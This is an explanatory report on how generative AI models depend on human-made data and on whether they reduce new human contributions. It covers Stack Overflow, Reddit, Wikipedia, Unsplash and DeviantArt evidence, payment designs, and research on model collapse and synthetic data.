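# Designing AI models to complement, not replace, the people whose data they use

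## How AI models use human-made data, and what it means to complement its makers

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or code on request. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They all depend on work that people made, such as encyclopedia articles, news reports, photographs, forum answers and software. A human data source is any person, community or organisation whose work goes into a model or its answers, such as a photographer, a newspaper or Wikipedia's volunteer editors.

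Someone who gets a good answer from a model has less reason to open the article, buy the photograph or post the question on a forum, and those visits, sales and questions are much of the reason people made the work. If enough of them stop, developers also lose new material for later models. Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed designs for models that would support their sources instead of replacing them. To judge these designs, it helps to know what a model does with human work and which losses lead people to stop making it.

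### Three uses of human work

Developers first use human-made data to train a model. For a language model, they collect a huge body of text and have the model predict each next word, slightly adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) after each attempt. Image models commonly learn by restoring pictures to which the developer has added noise. The trained model consists of weights rather than a stored collection of the training data. A language model can write a sentence about the Battle of Hastings without any record of which pages it learned from, although it sometimes reproduces passages nearly word for word.

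Retrieval happens later, when someone asks a question. The system searches for relevant documents and copies their text into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Regulators often call this grounding. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search results page, work this way. Because the system has a record of the documents it fetched, it can link to them, which a model answering from its weights alone cannot reliably do.

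People also make data specifically for models. Developers pay contractors to write sample answers or pick the better of two outputs, then train the model towards the outputs people preferred. Specialists write test questions that developers use to measure a model's performance. Some feedback is a free by-product of use. Search engines, for example, have long used people's clicks to judge which results were good. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, warn that chat interfaces discourage those clicks and so weaken this source of feedback.

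Companies separate these uses to differing degrees. OpenAI runs several crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot collects them for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question requires it. A site can allow the search crawler and refuse the training one. Google uses one main crawler to gather pages for search listings, AI features and model development, according to *Consultation* (2026), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed rules for Google's use of publishers' work. Several publishers told the regulator that if they could refuse only grounding, Google could use their work for fine-tuning instead, a further round of training on narrower material. The CMA's final rule, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), also covers fine-tuning.

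### Stock and flow

The stock of data is the work that already exists, and the flow is the new work people keep making. Copying does not use up the stock. Every novel published before 2020 would still exist after a model was trained on all of them. The flow is more fragile because it depends on choices people have not made yet. For example, a photographer deciding whether to get up before dawn tomorrow cares how much tomorrow's pictures will earn.

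Training draws mostly on existing human-made work. Retrieval draws on both existing and new work, and relies on new work for questions about something recent, such as this morning's court ruling or an error in last month's software release. Developers commission contractors' ratings and test questions themselves, so they already pay for that new work.

Deals between AI companies and publishers can pay for existing work or for new work. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that large licensing agreements seem to be slowing down while AI buyers start to pay publishers whose content appears in answers. He thinks publishers should also be paid for the library behind those answers. That may well be fair, since they bore the cost of building it. But a fee for the library pays for work that already exists, and it may not lead anyone to write another article.

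### The older exchange and the paradox of reuse

Search engines copied people's pages long before chatbots did, and for about two decades publishers had good reason to let them. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) describes the terms as "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic". A site could show visitors advertisements or sell them subscriptions, or its author could simply enjoy having readers. Agarwal and Sen, who study AI Overviews, add that publishers gain audience data, name recognition, and occasional readers who become subscribers over time. In CMA data from a set of news and press publishers, Google supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined.

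Crawlers have since come to copy more pages for each visitor they send. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* reports that crawlers for traditional search indexes read a site's content about twice, or less, for each visitor they sent. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said Google crawled two pages per visitor a decade ago, six by late 2024 and fifteen by the spring of 2025, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*. Prince gave those numbers before Cloudflare began publishing its own measurements, and the company sells tools for controlling crawlers, so they are better treated as a rough indication than as a data series.

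In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, described a "paradox of reuse" in which Wikipedia's content makes other technologies more useful, and those technologies then reduce people's need to visit Wikipedia. McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, tested the idea with a browser extension that silently removed Wikipedia material from Google's results.

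In one study, 22 people from a university community used the extension on their own computers for two to three weeks. Google accounted for 84.5% of the 298 visits to Wikipedia that the researchers logged. Google also seemed to benefit from Wikipedia. Participants clicked on something in 26.1% of searches when links to Wikipedia were visible and in 14.0% when the extension hid them, though the difference was only marginally significant after the researchers accounted for variation between participants.

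A larger study looked at knowledge panels, the boxes in which Google shows facts and summaries, often from Wikipedia. The researchers asked 224 online workers to look things up and hid the Wikipedia-based panels from some of them. Participants went on to Wikipedia after 11.1% of searches with the panels and 20.5% of searches without them. The panels also made participants more likely to credit Google as the source of the information (52% with the panels, 9% without).

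McMahon and colleagues did not measure whether fewer visits lead to fewer articles, but they described how it could happen. People have to visit Wikipedia to edit it, and the donation banners that then brought in almost 60% of its revenue need page views. Some Wikipedians feared a "death spiral" of fewer visitors, fewer editors and donors, and worse articles. However, the Wikimedia Foundation's figures from 2015 showed Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic rising slightly. The most active editors, who write most of Wikipedia, probably do not use Google to reach most of the pages they edit, though Google may have first brought them to the site. If so, the damage would appear late, as a shortage of new editors.

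Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a researcher blogging as nmvg argued in *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* that language models widen the problem, because they draw on Reddit, StackExchange and academic literature as well as Wikipedia while showing users fewer links. The post cites a rough estimate from 2011 that 99.98% of Wikipedia's readers never edit. On that figure, a site needs about 5,000 readers for each contributor and cannot tell in advance which reader that will be, so losing readers risks losing contributors. Later evidence supports this concern: AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% in an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, and activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, according to the literature review in *Good Question!* (2026).

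### Substitutes and complements

Copying is not necessarily harmful in itself. News aggregators such as Google News copy headlines and extracts, and although publishers have long complained about them, earlier studies mostly found that they helped publishers. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) cite evidence that traffic to other publishers fell when Google News lost its Associated Press stories, and that Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News was unavailable in Spain. Aggregators send readers to publishers' pages, whereas an AI summary can give readers what they need without a visit.

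Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use "substitute" and "complement" to describe the effect on a publisher's traffic. A slightly different definition is more useful for asking whether people will keep making things. A model is a substitute for a source if using the model lowers the return to making new work there, and a complement if it raises that return. The return is what the next work brings its maker, minus what it costs to make.

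A new set of pictures might cost a regional photographer 80 to make, counting her time, and earn her 100. She gains 20, so she keeps making them. If some of her customers then switch to an AI product and her earnings per set fall by 40%, to 60, she would lose 20 on each new set and stop making them.

Suppose an AI company pays the photographer a fixed 30 for her archive. She is richer than she was before AI, when she ended up with 20 by making a set. But she gets the 30 whether or not she makes another set, and making one would leave her with 10, so she is better off not making it. A payment for each new set would change her choice once it reaches 20.

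| Situation | Gain if she makes a new set | Gain if she makes none | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 | Makes it |
| Earnings fall by 40% | 60 − 80 = −20 | 0 | Stops |
| Fixed 30 for her archive | 30 + 60 − 80 = 10 | 30 | Stops |
| 20 for each new set | 20 + 60 − 80 = 0 | 0 | Breaks even |
| 25 for each new set | 25 + 60 − 80 = 5 | 0 | Makes it |

Let *c* be the cost of a new work, *r* what it earned before AI, *s* the share of those earnings that AI takes away, *p* a payment for each new work and *F* a fixed sum she gets either way. She makes the work if *F* + (1 − *s*)*r* + *p* − *c* is at least *F*. The *F* terms cancel, so *p* must be at least *c* − (1 − *s*)*r*, which here is 80 − 60 = 20.

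A payment of 20 keeps her working but covers only half of the 40 she lost. A payment can also compensate a maker without affecting whether he works. A colleague whose sets cost 50 would carry on at 60 without any payment, so paying him changes who bears the loss but adds no pictures. Another, whose sets cost 95, needs 35 to continue. Any single rate will therefore pay some makers more than they need to keep working and lose others.

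AI can also change costs. If AI editing tools cut the photographer's cost from 80 to 35, she keeps 25 from a set that earns only 60, compared with the original 20. AI is then a complement even though she sells less. Lost visits or sales are strong evidence of substitution, but they do not prove it.

The return to people who make the data does not have to be money. Wikipedia's editors often write for satisfaction or out of reciprocity, as *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) notes, and paying them individually would go against the spirit of the project. Their return is more likely to be readers and credit. nmvg suggests that AI companies could support such communities collectively, for example by paying for better tools.

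The rule about fixed sums has an exception. A small newsroom might spend 200 a year on rent, editors and lawyers and publish ten investigations that each earn 15 more than their own cost. The combined 150 does not cover the overheads, so the newsroom closes and all ten investigations are lost. A fixed licence fee of 60 a year would keep it open. This works if the payments stop when the newsroom closes, or if the owner is a charity or cooperative that cannot simply take the money as profit. The photographer's archive fee had no such condition.

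### Four questions for any design

The example leads to four questions to ask of any design that is meant to keep people working.

1. Does the benefit reach the people who make the work? Often a platform or publisher signs the deal and the maker gets only a share, which economists call the pass-through. If the photographer's agency hands on half, the AI company has to pay 40 per set for her to receive 20.
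2. Does the benefit rise with new work? If it doesn't, it rewards the stock, and the flow gains only where the money keeps an organisation alive.
3. Is it large enough to offset the loss? The sum has to cover the gap between the maker's cost and what she still earns. For a publisher, that gap may include things that are hard to price. Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to replace some advertising revenue but not the direct relationship with readers.
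4. Have researchers observed new work following? A design can look sound on paper and still fail, because nobody knows makers' costs in advance and some makers will have left for good. The CMA, for instance, expects its rules to improve the quality and availability of web content, which is a forecast that only later evidence can test.

Five groups of designs recur. Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a model to produce a given output, so that credit or money can go to the people who made them. In retrieval with citations, the model writes from documents fetched when a question is asked and links to them, in the hope that readers will follow the links. Output filters stop a model from showing text, code or images too close to protected work, and some designs also withhold an answer so that people still have a reason to go to the source. Crawler blocks and opt-outs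 let people and organisations refuse the use of their work for training or for AI answers. Payment ranges from one-off licences for an archive to fees for each use and revenue pools, in which a company sets aside part of an AI product's income and divides it among sources by a rule.

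## What happened to human contributions after AI systems began to answer

A drop in visits does not prove that people are producing less, so researchers have to count new work to learn whether AI reduces it.

The longest record comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Readers vote on the answers, the asker can accept one of them, and good answers earn their writers reputation points. The questions and answers stay public, and AI developers have used them heavily to train models that write code.

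### Stack Overflow's question counts

Anyone can query the site's database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these monthly totals from it:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released on the 30th) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

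The totals exclude deleted questions, so they change slightly over time. The total for July 2026 was 1,442 in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* and 1,175 when Cornelißen checked in October. Because there has been more time for questions from older months to be deleted, the true fall is probably steeper than the table shows.

Questions were already declining before ChatGPT, falling by 47% between the peak and November 2022, or about 7% a year. Many programmers blame that decline on the site closing questions quickly and treating beginners harshly. Between November 2022 and September 2026, questions fell by 99%, or about 70% a year. At the old rate of decline, the site would have received roughly 82,000 questions in September 2026.

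*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions other troubles in those years, including a moderators' strike in 2023 over the site's AI policy and the company's decision that October to lay off 28% of its staff. But the strike was itself about AI, and the layoffs followed a drop in use. Neither seems likely to explain more than a small part of a 99% fall.

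Several researchers have tried to isolate ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with less exposed platforms. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to Russian and Chinese equivalents, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable.

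Later estimates vary considerably. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists several. Xue and colleagues estimated an average fall of 14% on Stack Overflow, growing to 27.9% over time, although an earlier version of their study estimated only 2.6%. Quinn and Gutt found a fall of 18.2% among casual users. The studies use different comparison groups and periods, and question counts have since dropped so much further that these early estimates are now mainly useful for dating the start of the collapse.

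In a reply to critics reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community argued that they mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge. That is a fair point about existing material, since about 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still online, but it does not address the worry about new contributions. The reply also cites the company's annual survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions, while developers reported asking more advanced ones. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

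### Which questions and which users disappeared

The company is right that the mix of questions has changed. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a random sample of 54,600. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex, by a standard measure that does not rely on an AI model's judgement.

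These are shares of a shrinking total, however. If they held for the whole site, basic questions fell from about 37,000 in November 2022 to fewer than 300 in December 2025, and advanced questions fell from about 16,000 to about 2,200, a drop of 86%. So advanced questions became more common only relative to basic ones.

Han and colleagues also found that the share of questions shifted from subjects that had many questions before ChatGPT to subjects that had few. The decline in easy questions came almost entirely from the well-covered subjects, while difficult questions gained share everywhere. Across 30 programming languages, the shift was larger in the more popular ones. The researchers found no similar change when they repeated the analysis of subjects for 2019 to 2022.

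This is the pattern one would expect if people stopped asking questions that a model had already learned to answer from the archive. It also makes part of the loss less serious for future models, because another question about writing a loop in Python adds little to an archive that has thousands of them. An unanswered question about a new library is a bigger loss, because no older answer covers it.

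Questions put to a chatbot are also private. Cornelißen points out that the next person with the same problem cannot find the answer, or a comment warning that it no longer works in newer versions of the software.

The people who write answers matter as much as those who ask. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release. Among people with at least ten posts, they called those who mostly asked questions consumers and those who mostly answered producers. They then looked for breaks in each group's trend after the release.

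Consumers asked fewer questions and wrote more answers, but askers accepted a smaller share of those answers. The answers also became more similar to the ones GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, which suggests that some consumers were using AI to write them. Producers asked about as many questions as before, and more of them were about new topics. They had supplied most of the site's reliable answers, and they now wrote fewer answers, though askers accepted a larger share.

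Part of this change may come from how Kim and colleagues formed the groups. People who answer many questions one year will, on average, answer fewer the next, because some change jobs or lose interest. Some people who only asked questions will begin to answer them as they learn. The year used to sort people into groups ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so these ordinary changes would appear at the same time as any effect of AI. The growing similarity to GPT-3.5's answers is harder to explain this way.

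Other evidence also suggests that experts are leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). One likely reason is that when fewer people ask questions, experts have fewer chances to help or earn recognition, and so have less reason to stay, even if AI never answers their own questions. However, Quinn and Gutt found that the quality of contributions improved after ChatGPT as their number fell.

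Some people still prefer to ask other people. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of online question-and-answer communities and interviewed 11 of them. Respondents used AI for convenience and asked the communities when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when they needed to trust the answer. The researchers recruited partly through those communities, so the sample probably overrepresents people who still value them.

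### Reddit, and the problem of drift

Reddit has thousands of forums, some of them for practical questions about subjects such as law, money or computers. A chatbot can answer many of the same questions, so these forums ought to have shrunk as well.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 of these informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities with a similar range of sizes, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants. People in hobby communities mostly post projects, photos and chat, which a model cannot easily replace. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. For example, if posts rose by 8% in the informational communities and by 3% in the hobby ones, the estimated effect would be about 5%. Anything that affected all of Reddit equally would cancel out.

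From December 2022 to May 2023, ChatGPT's first six months, posts in informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. That rise could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall larger than 3.4%.

Steady counts could still hide a loss if AI-written posts had replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore used software that detects AI-written text to check 274,411 posts, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have to reach 5.1 points to hide even the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported for Reddit. This check is less reliable than the counts because the margin of error on some estimates extends past 5.1 points.

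They also repeated the main analysis at 66 earlier placebo dates, as if ChatGPT had been released on each one. Any effect found at these dates must be false. For informational communities, the average placebo effect was close to zero, as it should be. In six communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's real release, but the average fall at the placebo dates was also about 18%. These communities had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years, so the fall after ChatGPT's release is not good evidence that people were taking their questions to a chatbot.

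Communities for emotional support, such as r/GriefSupport, had been growing by about 11% a year relative to hobby communities. Anyone comparing support forums with curiosity forums would have found a large gap opening in an ordinary year, and could easily have attributed it to whatever was new at the time.

The placebo results most weaken Gao and Hahn's finding, which comes from comparing 17 Reddit advice communities with the same communities a year earlier. Any long-running decline would therefore count as an effect of ChatGPT. The results weaken any study that compares different kinds of community, or a single community before and after ChatGPT, without checking how those communities were already changing. Kim and colleagues' study of Stack Overflow users also has no unaffected group for comparison, although it allows for earlier trends.

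The result weakens the evidence from Stack Overflow much less. The earlier decline there was about 7% a year, far too slow to explain what followed, and Han and colleagues checked whether the change in subjects had also appeared in an earlier period. Ibrahim and Zaki themselves suggest that the two sites differ. Stack Overflow has stricter posting rules, so someone with a borderline question may prefer to ask a model, whereas people on Reddit often want the judgement of someone who has been in their position. The exact figure of 25% remains uncertain because a comparison with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow in those months.

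The 3.4% limit is only approximate. At individual placebo dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect, the comparison between informational and hobby communities gave results ranging from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. Drift of that size could hide a real fall of 5%, but not one of 25%.

Six months is also a short time, and most people had not yet started using chatbots. Over a longer window, ending in November 2025, posts in informational communities rose by 24% relative to those in hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews in the same period, and both may have changed how many people reached the site. Still, a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with a large delayed decline.

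### Wikipedia's editors

The evidence on Wikipedia editing is thinner. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu and colleagues compared articles that closely resemble what ChatGPT writes with articles that do not. After ChatGPT's release, both views and edits fell more for the similar articles, which is consistent with people editing less where AI can supply the same content. But the comparison does not show how much editing fell overall, since some editors may have moved from one kind of article to the other. The drift that Ibrahim and Zaki found on Reddit could also affect the comparison.

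Kim and colleagues describe a newer interview study with Wikipedia editors. Experienced editors used AI to explore and write about new topics, so it complemented their work. Newcomers who used AI often broke the site's guidelines, and other editors rejected their changes. If beginners' first edits are rejected more often, Wikipedia could lose future editors even while its existing ones become more productive. McMahon and colleagues' account of how Wikipedia might decline depends on such a shortage of newcomers.

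### Photographers on Unsplash

Stack Overflow's users were reacting to a tool that answered their questions in place of the site, but photographers on Unsplash, a stock-photo site, were reacting to the use of their work as training data. Their reaction came two years before good image generators were widely available.

Unsplash has about 6 million images from roughly 360,000 contributors, who let anyone use them for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released a set of 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI. It did not pay the contributors, who could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) examines what those contributors did next.

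Unsplash limited the release to nature pictures that its editors had already picked out as special. More than 25,000 pictures qualified, but the database query stopped at that number without sorting them. Neither a picture's popularity nor its age explains which ones were included. The researchers could therefore compare 8,298 contributors who had at least one image in the release with 3,754 who had qualifying images but none in it.

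People with more pictures were more likely to be included, so the two groups differed. The affected contributors had been uploading about three pictures a month, against just over one in the comparison group. Peukert and colleagues therefore measured each person against their own past record. Giving less weight to prolific contributors in one version of the analysis hardly changed the result. Uploads in the two groups had moved in parallel for the 18 months before the release.

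After the release, affected contributors uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month than the comparison group's trend would predict. But if contributors across the site slowed down by the same percentage, the more active group would lose more pictures, and the method could count some of that difference as an effect of the release. When the researchers used logarithms, which reduce the influence of prolific uploaders, the fall was closer to 15%.

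Few people left. By May 2023, about 4.5% of affected accounts had disappeared, versus about 3.8% in the comparison group. The released pictures were slightly less likely to have been deleted than the others. Most of the reaction came from people who kept their accounts and old pictures but added fewer new ones.

Contributors with the most to lose cut their uploads the most. Those whose pictures showed signs of professional equipment, such as very long lenses, uploaded about 1.2 fewer pictures a month, compared with 0.7 fewer for the rest. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire uploaded 1.6 fewer. Contributors with several images in the release cut their uploads by 45%, and those with only one by 22%. The overall effect grew from 34% before August 2022 to 49% afterwards, when the image generator Stable Diffusion was public and people could see what training data was for.

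Peukert and colleagues checked 1,084 contributors who also posted on Instagram and found that their posting there did not change. These photographers had neither stopped sharing pictures nor moved their uploads to Instagram, which suggests that they objected to what Unsplash had done. This is better news for the supply of human work than the 40% alone, although it does not help an AI developer who relies on Unsplash.

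The mix of new pictures changed too. The researchers turned each picture's keywords into a list of numbers representing its subject, then measured how close each new upload was to the older pictures on the site. New uploads from affected contributors were less varied, averaging about 5% more similar to the older pictures, and less novel, with about 29% more near matches. Most of this change disappeared when the researchers followed the same people over time. Individuals kept taking much the same kinds of picture, but those who took more unusual ones made up a smaller share of the total.

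The study covers only unpaid use, so it does not show what effect payment would have had. Contributors were not paid and could not refuse, so the results do not show whether they minded the lack of payment or the lack of choice. In terms of the earlier photographer example, the release lowered the return to uploading a new picture, but the study does not estimate how much payment would restore that return.

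One hint comes from Unsplash+, a subscription service the site started in October 2022, which pays contributors and forbids the use of their pictures for AI training. Affected contributors were three times as likely to join it as those in the comparison group. We can't tell whether the money or the protection from AI training attracted them. They were also more active to begin with, and might have joined a paid scheme more often anyway.

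### Artists on DeviantArt

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found a similar withdrawal among artists on DeviantArt, one of the largest art-sharing sites. On 11 November 2022 the site launched an image generator, DreamUp, and included its members' work in the training data by default. After protests, it reversed the default within two days, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting.

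Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 who made physical objects such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork, which an image generator cannot produce. None of them used AI in their own work. After DreamUp launched, digital artists published 21% fewer pieces a month than craft artists. This estimate is less firm than the one from Unsplash, because a simpler statistical method gives a fall of 12% that could be due to chance. Craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, possibly because DreamUp gave them ideas, which widens the gap. The data leave out accounts that artists had already deleted, which probably makes the fall look smaller than it was.

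In this case too, the artists kept working. Among 1,467 who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram, posting fell by 24% on DeviantArt, with no detectable change on Instagram. They did not hold back their best pieces from DeviantArt either. The works they shared on both sites had always drawn more likes on Instagram than the works they posted only there, and this difference stayed about the same.

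Artists who took up AI, about 11% of Lin's sample, published more, and the established artists among them published 55% to 60% more than before. A site that counted only total uploads could therefore miss that people who work without AI were withdrawing.

Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists on LOFTER, an Asian art platform, published 40% to 50% less after it introduced an image generator. The decline persisted after LOFTER removed the tool. When Graffiti Kingdom, another Asian art platform, banned such tools, creators who stayed became more active, while those worried about copyright posted less. A design may therefore recover less work after people have lost trust in a platform than it would have protected at the start.

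## What future models and human oversight still need from people

The photographers who stopped uploading and the programmers who stopped answering questions left their old work online, so future models lose only what they would have learned from newer work. That loss varies greatly between subjects. The best-known warning, which applies to every subject, is that models that learn from other models' output instead of people's may get steadily worse.

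### Model collapse

Researchers call this decline model collapse. It can happen when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a rare disease causes 1 in 1,000 cases of some symptom, and a model has learned that rate exactly. A developer uses it to generate 1,000 case descriptions and trains a second model on them. On average, one description will mention the disease, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none do, the second model cannot learn that the disease exists, and its output cannot teach a third model about it. An illness that causes half of all cases has almost no chance of disappearing this way.

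Developers can unintentionally speed up the loss of rare cases. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that settings which make a model favour its most likely words also remove rare cases from the text it produces.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that in a simple setting like this one, the loop must end with a model that produces a single outcome, however varied the original data. They then tested for this effect in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the passages, trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

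The average results were less dramatic than the rabbit example. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' error on real Wikipedia text rose, fell back a little and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, and performance dropped only slightly.

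The main experiment discarded the original text after the first round, which real developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding the original data with keeping it, using series of small language models trained on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, error on held-back stories rose over the rounds. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data only partly explains the difference, because models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew just as fast still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.

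Gerstgrasser and colleagues also showed why keeping old data limits error, using a much simpler model that fits a straight line to noisy data. Each round of training adds random error. If the first round's squared error is 1 and each dataset replaces the last, every later round adds another 1. If the developer keeps all the data, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of it and adds only 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

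| Rounds | New data replace the old | Synthetic data only, but more each round | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Larger models will not follow these numbers exactly. In a test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even though the researchers kept all the data. The models still produced both men and women but stopped producing glasses and accessories.

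### The debate since 2025

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues read 28 studies and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed a face generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One team called this collapse, and the other counted it as evidence that keeping the data prevents collapse.

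How collapse is defined also helps explain why *Context Collapse* (2026) can cite a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data may stop a model from improving further. A model's error can stay within limits and still be higher than it would have been with the same amount of human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparing error with that human-text baseline. This comparison is more useful for judging a fall in human contributions than checking whether error stays within limits, because it measures what additional human work would have been worth.

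Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will not rise catastrophically, since developers keep their old data and are getting better at filtering new data. They expect models to lose some rare material but cannot say how much or how quickly. In the simple setting of the disease example, the number of rounds before total collapse grows with the size of the dataset. With as much text as the public web holds, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed collapse beginning. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also found that forgetting is slow in several simple cases when there are many samples. These reassurances are about the dataset as a whole, though, and a fact that appears in it only once or twice can vanish in a single round.

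*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages by August 2026, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from a large public archive. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate accounts for errors by AI detectors, which flag some pages even from before 2022, when there was very little AI text.

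The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the sites with the weakest connections to the rest of the web. The weakly connected sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and they are often the only source for a local fact. But a roofer who has a chatbot tidy up his list of services still supplied the information in it. So the 24% overstates how much human information the web has lost, though it shows how much harder it has become to pick out text that people wrote.

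Developers of the leading models already hold large collections of text from before AI text was common, which should protect them from the worst forms of model collapse. But those collections contain nothing about events after the collection date. Most collapse research leaves this problem out by assuming that the world the models describe stays the same.

### Getting more out of the same human work

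Developers already make synthetic text on purpose. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model for which a data company, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Developers do this because, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the supply of high-quality human text no longer grows as fast as the computing power available to learn from it. The paper proposes a method for generating text from a limited human collection so that a model learns more from the same originals.

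A model can learn a fact more thoroughly by reading it in several forms, but rephrasing does not add facts. *It's All Training* (2026) offers a good test because its models were trained only on synthetic text built from a chosen set of source documents. When asked about people, places and other things outside those sources, one of the models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a comparable model trained on web pages. Declining is much better than inventing an answer, but the person asking still has to find the information somewhere else.

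Rephrasing makes new human work even more valuable relative to repeated work. A model can write as many summaries of photosynthesis as a developer wants, but the first description of a newly discovered plant may be the source for thousands of synthetic pages. A fall in human writing may therefore do little harm to future models if people keep reporting new things, but considerable harm if they stop.

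### Subjects where a machine can check the answer

Synthetic data becomes much more useful when a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. In an arithmetic test in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model generated 10 million examples, 50 times the size of its own training set. A second model trained on them without checking did worse than the first. With a perfect checker selecting the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. The second model overtook the first even with a weak checker, one that scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means choosing at random and 1 means choosing perfectly.

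Developers can train models by practice. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The program can check every logical step of a mathematical proof or run a set of tests on code. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a system that created something new without human examples. People still choose the problems and write many of the tests, but the model needs little new human text to improve.

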